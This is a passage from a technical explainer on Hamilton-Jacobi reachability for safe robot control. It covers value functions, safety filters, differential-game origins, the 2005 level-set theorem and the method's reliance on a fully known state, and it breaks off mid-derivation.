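# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for safe control: its guarantee and its reliance on a designed, fully observed state

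## States, observations and safety filters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method in control theory for working out whether a machine can still avoid failure, and how. An engineer describes the machine by a handful of variables, marks the combinations that count as failure, and computes every situation from which failure is unavoidable. The same computation yields a control policy that keeps the machine out of those situations, even under the worst wind, wear or model errors the engineer has allowed for. Roboticists have used the method on cars, drones and walking robots. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the engineer chose the right variables and that the controller knows their exact values at every moment. Both assumptions may be false for a robot that works from camera images.

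### A car on a track

A system's state is the set of variables that, together with the inputs, determine how the system evolves. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small race car as its running example. The car's state has five variables: two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) also includes the surroundings in the state, so the state of a robot in a crowded room would include the people around it.

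Two kinds of input act on the state. The control, or action, is what the machine sets, here how hard the car accelerates along its path and how hard it turns. The disturbance is everything that the machine does not control and the model does not predict, such as gusts, a worn motor or modelling error. In the robust version of the theory, the engineer only bounds the disturbance and requires safety against every disturbance within that bound.

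The five numbers are a designed state, meaning that an engineer chose them. The car's sensors provide observations, such as a camera image, a noisy position reading or a laser scan, rather than the state itself. In the same tutorial's second, more realistic study, one version of the controller receives 20 laser readings of the track's edges, each with a range of at most five metres, instead of the car's sideways distance from the racing line. Different states can produce the same observation, for instance on two stretches of track that look alike.

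The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the race car, these are all states in which it is off the track, its speed is outside the range from 0.1 to 1.5 metres per second, or it is turning faster than 60 degrees per second. Because of the lower speed limit, the car cannot stay safe by stopping. The theory requires a graded measure rather than a yes-or-no test, so engineers encode the failure set in a margin function $l(x)$, which is positive at states outside the set and zero or negative at states inside it. This function is usually a signed distance, which measures how far a state is from failure or, with a minus sign, how deep it is inside the failure set. Papers use different sign conventions and treat zero differently, but these differences do not affect the substance of the theory.

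### Safe for now and safe for good

The margin describes the present, and a good margin is compatible with certain disaster. Take a simpler car that heads straight for a wall, $p$ metres away, at $v$ metres per second, with brakes that can shed 5 metres per second every second. The margin is just $p$. The car needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so the closest it will come to the wall, if it brakes as hard as it can from now on, is

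$$V(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

At 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 40 metres. With the wall 50 metres away, the margin is 50 and $V$ is 10. With the wall 30 metres away, the margin is still positive at 30, but $V$ is −10 and a crash is certain. An action that violates no constraint now can therefore carry the system to a state from which no action avoids catastrophe, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the basic problem of safety-critical control.

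The value function $V$ is the smallest margin the system will meet under the best control and the worst disturbance. If the brakes deliver a deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s², depending on the road, the worst case is 4, so the stopping distance grows to 50 metres and the value at 50 metres drops from 10 to zero. Few systems have a formula as short as the one above, so engineers usually compute $V$ numerically, working backward in time from the failure set.

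The states with positive value form the safe set. The remaining states, from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon considered, form the backward reachable tube. A safety-preserving policy is a control law that keeps the system in the safe set if it starts there. Full braking is one such policy in the example of the car and the wall. For the race track, Wang and colleagues computed the safe set numerically and plotted it for several speeds. The set shrinks inward from the track's edges as the car goes faster, because a faster car needs more room to turn away.

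A guarantee does not strictly need the whole of this set. It needs only a region that excludes failure states and that some policy can keep the system inside. Hsu and colleagues point out that such regions are often easy to find but useless. For example, a robot in a static room can stay safe by standing still in a collision-free position, but only if it never moves. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. The value function gives the largest region of this kind, and so the most freedom that the guarantee permits.

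### The filter that switches

Something has to use that freedom. The task policy is the controller that pursues the goal, whether a lap time or a bag lifted off a table, and it may be a neural network, a conventional planner or a person with a joystick. A safety filter is a mechanism that checks the task policy's action and replaces or corrects it when safety requires. The simplest kind, the least-restrictive filter, goes through the same routine at every control cycle. It takes the action that the task policy proposes and uses the model to predict the next state under that action, assuming the worst disturbance. It looks up the value of that predicted state. If the value exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$, the proposed action goes through untouched; if not, the filter discards it and applies the safety-preserving policy, which in this role also goes by the name of fallback policy. In symbols,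 with $f$ for the model's prediction of the next state,

$$u = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(x) & \text{if } \min_{d} V\big(f(x,\pi_{\text{task}}(x),d)\big) > \epsilon,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the car with the reliable brakes runs this filter ten times a second, with $\epsilon = 0$, while the driver tries to hold a speed of 20 metres per second. When the car is 50 metres from the wall, the filter predicts that it will be at 48 metres at the next step, with a value of 8, and allows the driver's action. When the car is 41 metres from the wall, the filter predicts 39 metres and a value of −1, so it brakes instead, and the car stops one metre from the wall.

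From any state in the safe set, the fallback policy can keep the system there whatever the disturbance. The filter allows another action only if the next state is also in the safe set, so the fallback is still available at the next cycle and the same reasoning applies again. The filter may never use the fallback, but it must keep it available. Because this argument doesn't depend on the task, an engineer can build the filter without knowing the task policy, and change the task policy without changing the filter.

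In theory the threshold can be zero. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, set it at 0.4 for a simulated robot that lifts a block and at 0.3 for a real arm, and they explain that practitioners leave such a cushion for numerical error and delay. (Their predictions come from a world model, a neural network that has learned how a scene changes under the robot's actions.)

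Delay between controller updates can alone cause a safety filter to fail. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) simulated a small car among four obstacles, with a task policy that deliberately ignored them. The filter acted when the value of the current state reached zero, which is correct if the controller can react instantly. With an update every 0.1 seconds, only 11 of 100 runs were free of collisions, because the car could enter the backward reachable tube between updates. Borquez then made the filter act earlier, at any state from which the car could reach the tube within one update under the worst-case action and disturbance. This raised the number of collision-free runs from 11 to 67 with updates every 0.1 seconds, and from 6 to 86 with updates every 0.4 seconds.

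That is a large improvement, but it falls short of the guarantee that the paper states as a proposition. Borquez attributes the shortfall to the value function's assumption that the control can change continuously, which makes the fallback weaker in practice than in theory. The grid may also have contributed, since its cells measured two centimetres and the median collision with the earlier trigger was less than two centimetres deep. Borquez assumed perfect state estimation and an exact model throughout to isolate the effect of timing.

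### The filter that corrects

A switching filter can also make for an uncomfortable ride. If the task policy keeps driving the system toward the edge of the safe set, the fallback pushes it back each time, and the controls chatter as the two policies alternate. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes one remedy. The filter still intervenes at the edge, but among the actions that hold the value constant, it chooses the one closest to the task policy's action.

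Control barrier functions begin the correction earlier. A control barrier function $h$ is a smooth function of the state, non-negative on a safe region, whose permitted rate of decrease is limited so that the system stays in that region. The condition on it is that at every state in the region

$$\sup_{u}\ \nabla h(x)\cdot f_c(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $f_c(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the most favourable rate of change of $h$ that any available action can bring about. Well inside the region $h$ may fall quickly, near the edge only slowly, and at the edge not at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the requirement at the edge to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s; the modern version extends it to the interior.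 The filter then picks, from the actions that satisfy the inequality, the one nearest to the task action. When the dynamics are linear in the action, this is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve in real time.

In the example of the car and the wall, with $V$ itself as $h$ and $\alpha(h)=h$, the inequality lets a driver travelling at 20 metres per second hold speed at 60 metres from the wall but not accelerate. At the same speed, it requires half the available braking at 50 metres and all of it at 40 metres. The switching filter would not intervene until 42 metres, and would then brake fully. The smooth correction therefore gives the driver less freedom, but a steeper $\alpha$ restores some of it by letting the car come closer before braking starts.

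A valid $h$ is hard to find. The value function qualifies wherever it is smooth enough. Wang and colleagues computed it numerically and used it in a barrier-type filter, and their race car finished all 100 trials without a collision. With a barrier function they derived by a standard analytical method, the car finished 68 of the 100 trials. That method covered only the track's edges and ignored the limits on the car's controls, so the result is better evidence that such functions are hard to construct than that the condition itself is weak.

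### Knowing the state

Every filter above needs a value for $x$, but the controller has only a belief, which is either a probability distribution over the states given the observations so far or the set of states consistent with those observations. The common shortcut, certainty equivalence, treats a single estimate as the true state. Suppose the car's range sensor reads 50 metres but can be off by up to 12 metres in either direction. Under certainty equivalence the value is 10 and the driver carries on. But the set of possible distances runs from 38 to 62 metres, and at 38 metres the value is −2. Hsu and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the state "always a simplification", though acceptable in many settings, and assume it for most of their review because most of the literature does. Three years later, Wang and colleagues still list partial observability as an open problem.

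The filter can go wrong because a reading is inexact or because the state lacks a variable that matters. On ice, for example, the car's brakes deliver a deceleration of only 2 instead of 5, so it needs 100 metres to stop. At 50 metres the true value is −50, but the formula still gives 10 because it contains only distance and speed. A better range sensor or speedometer won't reveal the error, because the missing variable is grip. Adding grip to the state corrects the formula, but the car may have no way to measure grip until it brakes. If grip is in the state but its value is unknown, the remedy is better sensing or a filter that takes the whole belief into account, rather than another redesign of the state.

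In real systems, too, a relevant variable may be missing from the state or included but unobserved. The five-variable race car model omits tyre slip, which Wang and colleagues include in the seven-variable model of their second study. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), the shape of the track is a variable outside the vehicle's state, and changing it changes which states are recoverable. A value function computed for one circuit can therefore be wrong on another, even when the controller has complete information about the car. When a pedestrian is behind a parked van, the engineer can easily include the pedestrian's position in the state, but the sensors cannot measure it.

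An engineer can sometimes make up for an omission by enlarging the disturbance. If the bound allows for any braking between 2 and 5, the guarantee holds on ice again, but the car must then start braking 100 metres from the wall even on a dry road. Hsu and colleagues mention the limiting case, in which the disturbance can set the next state to anything. That model fits every recorded history, but no state is safe under it.

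Both problems can occur in one task. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The cameras cannot see where the sweets lie inside the bag, so their positions are unknown. The researchers add that even with full information, it would be extremely difficult to specify which states count as a spill or to model how the arm, soft bag, sweets and table interact. A designer who knew the positions would still have to work out which variables determine whether the sweets fall.

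## From pursuit games to the maximal safe set, 1965 to 2005

The worst-case reasoning behind the value function began as military research. Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician, joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, where he and his colleagues studied how to steer a missile at an enemy aircraft. MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* quotes him recalling that they kept proposing schemes for the missile and then finding manoeuvres that would let the aircraft escape. He concluded that the question had no answer unless they also asked how the aircraft should best evade. He coined the name "differential game" for such problems, in which two players with opposed aims continuously steer one system.

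Isaacs's first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), describes a motorist trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park. The pedestrian can only hope to hold out until rescue comes. Other mathematicians told Isaacs that the theory was too hard and not rigorous, a journal rejected the report, and he left RAND in 1954. According to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, he published the theory only in RAND's internal papers until his book *Differential Games* appeared in 1965.

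Isaacs distinguished games of kind from games of degree. Whether the car can catch the pedestrian at all is a game of kind, and how long the capture takes is a game of degree. Safety is a game of kind, since a robot either hits something or doesn't. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, explains that the solution to such a game is a barrier: a surface with the states from which the pursuer can force a capture on one side, and the states from which the evader can always escape on the other. The pursuer can stop the state from crossing the barrier outward, and the evader can stop it from crossing inward. Let $f(x,u,d)$ now stand for the rate at which the state changes, with $u$ for the evader's control and $d$ for the pursuer's. If $\nu$ points away from the barrier on the evader's side, then at every smooth point of the barrier

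$$\max_u \min_d\ \nu\cdot f(x,u,d) = 0.$$

Isaacs and his successor John Breakwell traced barriers backward from the edge of the capture region, piece by piece, and checked that the pieces left no gap for the evader to slip through. Each new game needed its own analysis. Reachability replaces this work with a computation that an engineer can run on any model with few enough variables. It turns the game of kind into a game of degree, so the engineer computes how close the robot comes to an obstacle and uses the result to tell whether it hits.

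### The closest approach as a score

Suppose the game runs from time $t$ to time $T$. A control signal $u(\cdot)$ and a disturbance signal $d(\cdot)$ carry the system from its starting state $x$ along a trajectory $x(\tau)$. The score is the smallest margin along the way,

$$J = \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l\big(x(\tau)\big).$$

A single violation makes $J$ zero or negative, even if the system leaves the failure set a moment later. If the score used only the final margin, a car that hit a pedestrian and then drove clear would count as safe.

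The control should make $J$ large, and the theory treats the disturbance as an opponent that makes it small. The value function is the score when both do so as well as possible:

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\delta}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l\big(x(\tau)\big), \qquad d(\cdot)=\delta[u](\cdot).$$

Here $\delta$ is a disturbance strategy, a rule that assigns a disturbance signal to every control signal. The rule must be non-anticipative, meaning that if two control signals agree up to time $s$, their disturbance signals must also agree up to time $s$. For example, a gust three seconds into a drive may depend on everything the driver has done up to and including that moment, but not on what she does later.

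Real controllers use feedback, computing the action from the current state. Defining the game with feedback on both sides is difficult because the best feedback policy often jumps, for example from hard left on one side of a line to hard right on the other. With such a policy, Bernhard notes, the equation of motion may have no solution, or several. Non-anticipative strategies avoid this difficulty. Bernhard credits them to Varaiya, Roxin, and Elliott and Kalton, whose papers appeared between the late 1960s and 1972.

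The definition gives the disturbance a slight advantage, because it can react to the control at the same instant. Suppose the distance to a hazard grows at the rate $|u-d|$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. If $d$ can depend on $u$, setting $d = u$ holds the distance constant. If $u$ could depend on $d$ instead, the control could always make the distance grow at a rate of at least 1. In many models the advantage disappears because the control and the disturbance each add their own term to the rate of change. The Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the advantage otherwise makes the set of unsafe states slightly larger.

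Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, deliberately accept this advantage, since for safety it is better to call too many states unsafe than too few. They warn that a larger source of pessimism is engineers' common practice of using the disturbance to cover an unknown parameter, such as a vehicle's mass. The theory then allows that parameter to jump around within its range from one instant to the next, although a real vehicle's mass hardly changes during a journey.

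### An equation for the value

Computing $V$ from its definition would mean searching over all control signals and all disturbance strategies. Dynamic programming reduces this to a condition at each instant. Isaacs found the idea independently and called it the tenet of transition; most people know it as Bellman's principle of optimality. Split the horizon at a time $h$ after the start. The smallest margin over the whole horizon is either the smallest margin during the first $h$ seconds or the smallest margin after that, whichever is less, so

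$$V(x,t)=\inf_{\delta}\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min\Big\{\min_{\tau\in[t,t+h]} l\big(x(\tau)\big),\ V\big(x(t+h),\,t+h\big)\Big\}.$$

The present moment counts toward the minimum, so $V(x,t)\le l(x)$. Removing the first term inside the braces can only raise the right-hand side, so $V(x,t)$ is also at most the value that the players reach at time $t+h$. Over a short step that value differs from $V(x,t)$ by about $h\,(\partial V/\partial t+\nabla V\cdot f)$. Dividing by $h$ and letting it shrink to zero gives

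$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H(x,\nabla V)\ \ge\ 0, \qquad H(x,q)=\max_{u}\min_{d}\ q\cdot f(x,u,d).$$

The function $H$ is the Hamiltonian. When $q=\nabla V$, it is the fastest rate at which the control can raise the value by moving the state, against the worst disturbance. The minimum over $d$ is inside the maximum over $u$ because the disturbance may depend on the current control.

If the present margin is strictly larger than the value, the closest approach still lies ahead. The first term inside the braces then has no effect over a short enough step, and the inequality for $H$ becomes an equality. At every state, therefore, at least one of the two inequalities holds with equality, which gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

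$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H(x,\nabla V),\ \ l(x)-V(x,t)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x).$$

At the final time only the present margin counts, so $V$ equals $l$. A solver starts there and works backward. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, use the equation in this form, and give the safety-preserving policy that comes with it:

$$u^*(x,t)\in\arg\max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V(x,t)\cdot f(x,u,d).$$

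Once the solver has found $V$, the controller can choose actions without planning a trajectory. At each instant, it looks up the gradient of $V$ at the current state and picks the action with the best worst-case effect on the value.

### The car and the wall

The car from the previous section, whose margin is its distance $p$ to the wall, is simple enough to solve by hand. The distance changes at the rate $-v$ and the speed $v$ at the rate $-u+d$, where the driver can choose any braking $u$ up to 5 m/s² and the disturbance $d$ can take away up to some fixed amount. Let $a$ be the braking that remains in the worst case. For a horizon long enough for the car to stop, the earlier formula generalises to

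$$V(p,v)=p-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The gradient is $(1,\,-v/a)$, so the Hamiltonian is the best worst-case value of $-v+\frac{v}{a}(u-d)$. For a car moving toward the wall, this is largest when $u$ is as large as possible, so the policy is to brake fully. In the worst case $u-d$ then equals $a$, which makes the Hamiltonian zero. The value doesn't depend on time, so the first term of the variational inequality is also zero. The second term, $v^2/2a$, is positive, so the equation holds. If the car is rolling backward, away from the wall, it is already at its closest approach and $V=p$. The second term is then zero and the first is positive.

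At 12 metres from the wall and 10 metres per second, with reliable brakes, the stopping distance is 10 metres and the value is 2 metres. The driver can wait a fifth of a second before braking. At 9 metres and the same speed, the value is already −1 metre. Even if the driver brakes fully at once, the car hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later, at a little over 3 metres per second.

If a disturbance can remove 1 m/s² of braking, $a$ falls to 4 m/s² and the value at 12 metres falls to −0.5 metres. The car may still stop in time if the brakes work well, but no driver can guarantee that it will.

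The value also depends on the horizon. With reliable brakes and a horizon of $\tau$ seconds that ends before the car stops, the value at 10 metres per second is $p-10\tau+\tfrac{5}{2}\tau^2$.

| Horizon | Value from 12 m | Value from 9 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m | 9 m |
| 1 s | 4.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.6 m | −0.4 m |
| 2 s or longer | 2 m | −1 m |

A computation with a one-second horizon would classify the car at 9 metres as safe. As the horizon lengthens, values fall and the backward reachable tube grows. At this speed, the values stop changing once the horizon reaches two seconds, because the car has stopped by then. Isaacs's barrier is the curve $p=v^2/2a$. Under full braking and the worst disturbance, a state on the curve moves along it until the car stops at the wall.

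### Creases in the value function

The derivation above assumed that $V$ has a gradient everywhere, but it often lacks one at some points. For example, if a robot is driving straight at a pillar and can pass equally well on either side, $V$ has a crease along the centre line, where its slope changes abruptly. The equation therefore needs a weaker notion of solution than a smooth function that satisfies it at every point.

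If the equation has to hold only where the gradient exists, too many functions satisfy it. An example is the equation $|V'|=1$ between −1 and 1, with $V=0$ at both ends. The distance to the nearer end satisfies it except at the midpoint, but any zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that starts and ends at zero also satisfies it except at its corners. In 1983 Crandall and Lions published the definition of a viscosity solution, which singles out one of these functions. Where $V$ has a corner, the slopes of smooth functions that touch it from above or below must satisfy the equation as an inequality. When the example is written as $|V'|-1=0$, this means that a solution can have peaks but no valleys, so the only solution is the distance function, which has a single peak.

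Evans and Souganidis applied this idea to differential games in 1984, and Lions and Souganidis (1984) discussed the connection with dynamic programming in *Differential Games, Optimal Control and Directional Derivatives of Viscosity Solutions*. As Bernhard states the theorem, a game of finite duration has a value in non-anticipative strategies under suitable regularity conditions, and this value is the only bounded, uniformly continuous viscosity solution of Isaacs's equation. The rival definitions of the value that mathematicians had proposed since the 1960s all give the same function. The uniqueness matters most to an engineer, because it means that a numerical method that converges to the viscosity solution converges to the value of the game.

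### Working with sets instead

Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, finds the same safe states without a value function. Its basic object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one trajectory satisfies the constraints indefinitely. When there is an opponent, the corresponding set is the discriminating kernel. To compute it, one starts with every state outside the failure set, deletes those from which the opponent can force the system out, and repeats this on the remaining states until there are none to delete.

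Mitchell and colleagues regard this formulation as equivalent to theirs for the problems they study, and more general in some respects because it allows certain kinds of discontinuous dynamics. At the time, it also had numerical schemes that were guaranteed to err on a chosen side, while theirs did not. However, a set only specifies whether a state is inside or outside it. On a grid, its edge is uncertain by about one cell, and it gives no information about what to do at states further from the edge.

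A continuous value function is more informative. If two neighbouring grid points have values of 0.3 and −0.1, the edge of the safe set lies about three quarters of the way from the first to the second. A value that drops quickly as the system moves also gives warning long before it reaches zero.

Another established method computed the shortest time in which the opponent can force a failure. In the braking example at 10 metres per second, a car just inside the 10-metre stopping distance hits the wall after almost two seconds, but a car just outside it never does. The time to failure jumps from two seconds to infinity at the edge the engineer wants to locate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that solvers handle such jumps badly and that refining the grid takes much more computation. Halving the cell size in three dimensions multiplies the running time by at least eight.

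### The theorem of 2005

The paper by Mitchell and colleagues combined the games, the viscosity solutions and the numerical methods. In earlier attempts by members of the group, one equation produced discontinuous solutions, which are hard to compute accurately. Another worked numerically but was unsound for some problems with non-convex sets.

The difficulty was the minimum over time. The standard theory covered games that players score at the final moment, and in such a game the controller can "avoid" an obstacle by driving through it before time runs out. For their proof, Mitchell and colleagues gave the disturbance one more input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole motion of the system. By choosing 0, the disturbance can freeze the system as soon as it enters the failure set, so that a score at the final moment is enough. Freezing never takes the system to a state that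 it would not have visited anyway, so it creates no new failures. Minimising over the extra input replaces $H$ by the smaller of $H$ and zero:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min\big\{0,\,H(x,\nabla V)\big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x).$$

When the margin function doesn't change with time, this equation has the same solution as the variational inequality. Mitchell and colleagues proved that the backward reachable tube is exactly the set of states where this solution is zero or negative.

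The theorem needed a correction for states with a value of exactly zero. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show that it also requires the velocities the disturbance can produce to form a convex set for each state and control. The failure set must be closed, meaning it includes its boundary. Under these two conditions, and the usual assumptions that the dynamics are continuous and sufficiently regular and that the inputs range over closed and bounded sets, the safe states are exactly those with $V>0$.

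Their counterexample is a point that moves upward at constant speed toward a single-point obstacle. Its sideways velocity is $u+d$, where the control can take any value from −1 to 1 but the disturbance only −1 or 1. By switching very fast, the disturbance can keep the point arbitrarily close to the collision course, so the value is zero. But it can't keep the point exactly on course, because it can't choose 0. The controller can wait until the point drifts to one side and then push at full strength in that direction, after which the point can't return. The state is therefore safe even though its value is zero. If the disturbance can take every value between −1 and 1, it can cancel the control exactly, and the collision is unavoidable. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry about the error, which is reasonable, since no computed value is accurate enough to distinguish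 zero from a very small positive number.

### Why the policy keeps the system safe

The theorem of 2005 concerns sets. Mitchell and colleagues still listed control laws with a proof of safety as future work, although the main argument for them is short. Suppose the system starts at a state where $V(x,t)>0$ and follows $u^*$. As long as $V$ is smooth along the way, then for every disturbance within the bound

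$$\frac{d}{d\tau}V\big(x(\tau),\tau\big)=\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\nabla V\cdot f(x,u^*,d)\ \ge\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H(x,\nabla V)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The first inequality holds because $u^*$ achieves the maximum in $H$ against the worst disturbance, and no other disturbance does more harm. The second is part of the variational inequality. The value therefore never falls along the trajectory. Since the margin is never smaller than the value, it stays at or above the positive initial value, and the system stays out of the failure set until time $T$. If $V$ has stopped changing as the horizon lengthens, as it does for the braking car, it no longer depends on time and the guarantee holds indefinitely.

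The safe set is also the largest region in which safety can be guaranteed against a disturbance with the information the theory allows it. Any larger region contains a state where the value is zero or negative. By the theorem, the disturbance has a strategy from that state that leads to failure against every control signal, whatever policy produced it.

In the example, the car at 12 metres with reliable brakes starts with a value of 2. After one second of full braking, it is 4.5 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second, so its value is still $4.5-25/10 = 2$. Braking less hard would lower the value.

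The gradient doesn't exist at a crease, so the short proof fails there. The robot in front of the pillar has two equally good choices and must commit to one. Creases also cause trouble in computation. Bernhard points out that optimal strategies depend on the value's gradient, so a numerical method can approximate the value well and still give a poor policy.

### Air3D, the standard test

Mitchell and colleagues tested their solver on a pursuit game with a known answer. Two vehicles move in a plane at constant speed, each with a maximum turn rate. The pursuer wins if it comes within a distance $R$ of the evader. Older papers use the name "game of two identical cars", while reachability researchers call it Air3D, since the vehicles could be two aircraft at the same altitude.

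Two positions and a heading for each vehicle make six variables, but only the relative position and heading matter. With the evader fixed at the origin and facing along the first axis, the state consists of the pursuer's coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ and its relative heading $x_3$. If both vehicles travel at speed $s$, then

$$\dot x_1=-s+s\cos x_3+u\,x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=s\sin x_3-u\,x_1,\qquad \dot x_3=d-u,$$

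where $u$ is the evader's rate of turn and $d$ the pursuer's. The terms with $u\,x_2$ and $u\,x_1$ appear because the frame of reference turns with the evader. The margin is $l=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}-R$, which makes the failure set a cylinder, because a collision counts at any relative heading.

The Hamiltonian is easy to compute because each input enters in a term of its own. With $q=\nabla V$ and a maximum rate of turn $\omega$ for both vehicles,

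$$H=q_1\,s(\cos x_3-1)+q_2\,s\sin x_3+\omega\,\big|q_1x_2-q_2x_1-q_3\big|-\omega\,|q_3|.$$

The evader and the pursuer always turn at their maximum rates, and the sign of $q_1x_2-q_2x_1-q_3$ gives the evader's direction. The backward reachable tube stops growing after a finite time. Its final shape extends far ahead of the evader but hardly at all behind it, because both vehicles can only move forward.

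When the vehicles are identical, differential game theory yields exact points on the surface of this tube, which makes the game a good test of the solver. Mitchell and colleagues compared their computed surface with about 240,000 such points. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3 percent of a cell. The tube's sharp edges are difficult for a numerical method, so the result is good evidence that the solver works in three dimensions. In *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (2004), Mitchell had made similar comparisons on other two- and three-dimensional problems. Air3D is still in use more than twenty years later, and Paudel and Borquez chose it as one of three case studies for a version of reachability that allows for estimation error.

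The group also applied the game to recorded air traffic, using the tube as a warning system. They computed tubes in advance for a range of speeds and turning limits, with a required separation of five nautical miles, and checked pairs of aircraft in about 1,600 examples from the control centre in Oakland, California. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. However, no aircraft flew the evader's policy.

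### The price of a grid

The solver stores the value at every point of a grid that covers the state space. With 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional problem such as Air3D has $100^3=10^6$ values, and a six-dimensional problem has $100^6=10^{12}$. At eight bytes per value, memory rises from 8 megabytes to 8 terabytes, and the solver must update every value at each time step. Without the change to relative coordinates, the game of two cars would have needed six dimensions.

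In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could study systems with up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five dimensions were slow but feasible with enough memory. A decade later, Bernhard wrote that no practical solution method existed beyond three or four dimensions, except in special cases such as linear dynamics with quadratic costs. The five-variable race car of Wang and colleagues is therefore already a large problem for a grid. Faster hardware helps, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver for graphics processors. But with 100 grid points per dimension, a hundredfold increase in speed and memory allows only one more variable.

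Engineers can also split a large system into overlapping subsystems, each with only some of the variables, as Li (2020) does in *Enabling Safe and Robust Control of Robots via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Each subsystem treats its missing variables as disturbances, with bounds taken from the tubes of the other subsystems. Li applied this method to a six-variable model of a car that earlier researchers had considered intractable. Because the missing variables may take their worst values, the method can only enlarge the computed tube. The guarantee still holds, but the safe set may no longer be the largest possible. The method works best when each variable depends on only a few others. Neural networks avoid the grid, but they also lose the guarantee of accuracy unless a further check restores it.

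Each variable engineers add to the state makes the model more accurate and the computation about a hundred times larger, so they have a strong reason to leave variables out.

### The conditions of the guarantee

The theorem is about the model, so it applies to a real machine only if the model's equations are correct. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, which the formula ignores. At 10 metres per second the car travels 3 metres in that time, so the state at 12 metres has a true value of −1, not the computed 2. The equations also have to include every variable that matters, and the controller has to know the values of those variables at every instant. Bernhard calls this complete information and makes it part of the definition of the game.

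The guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within its bound. With $a=4$, a car at 14 metres and 10 metres per second has a value of 1.5. But if the road is so wet that only 3 m/s² of braking remains, the car needs almost 17 metres to stop. A wider bound would have covered this case, but the engineer can't derive the right width from the mathematics.

The system has to start inside the safe set. From 9 metres, the policy softens the crash but can't prevent it. The same is true if the situation changes suddenly, for instance if a child runs into the road 9 metres ahead, because that counts as a new start under the theorem. The controller must also apply the policy without delay once the system reaches the edge of the set. Borquez's simulations show how important this is, since many collisions happened between updates.

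Finally, the theorem applies to the exact solution of the equation, while a computer finds an approximate one. Mitchell and colleagues say their solver's error can have either sign. At 10 metres per second and with reliable brakes, the true edge of the safe set is 10 metres from the wall. A solver with one-metre grid cells might put it at 9.5 metres. The computed value for a car at 9.7 metres would then be positive, even though the car would need another 30 centimetres to stop before the wall.

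## Why the guarantee needs a complete and exactly known state

The argument that the safety-preserving policy works depends on the state $x$ at every step. Some steps require $x$ to contain the right variables, and others require the controller to know their values.

### Where the derivation uses the state

The score of a trajectory is the smallest value of $l(x(\tau))$ along it, so $x$ alone must determine whether the system has failed. Suppose a robot arm carries an open bag of sweets and $x$ contains only the arm's joint angles. The angles can be the same whether the sweets are in the bag or on the floor, so no function $l$ of the angles can identify a spill.

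Dynamic programming splits the horizon after $h$ seconds and replaces everything that happens later by one number, $V(x(t+h),t+h)$. This is valid only if any two histories that end in the same $x$ leave the system with the same possible futures. If they don't, no single number is right for both, and the variational inequality does not describe the real system.

The Hamiltonian is maximized over $u$ separately at each state $x$, so the controller must know $x$ to achieve that maximum. The policy $u^*(x,t)$ uses the gradient of $V$ at the current state, and $V$ is guaranteed not to fall only if that state is the true one. The controller needs the true state at every instant because the proof adds up the change in $V$ over the whole trajectory.

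The order of the choices is easier to see in discrete time. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, asked how to keep a system inside a prescribed region $X_k$ at every step $k$, when the next state is $f(x,u)+g(w)$ and $w$ is a bounded disturbance. They worked backward from the last step. If $S_{k+1}$ contains the states from which the controller can still succeed at step $k+1$, then

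$$E_{k+1}=\{z:\ z+g(w)\in S_{k+1}\ \text{for every } w\},\qquad S_k=\{x\in X_k:\ f(x,u)\in E_{k+1}\ \text{for some } u\}.$$

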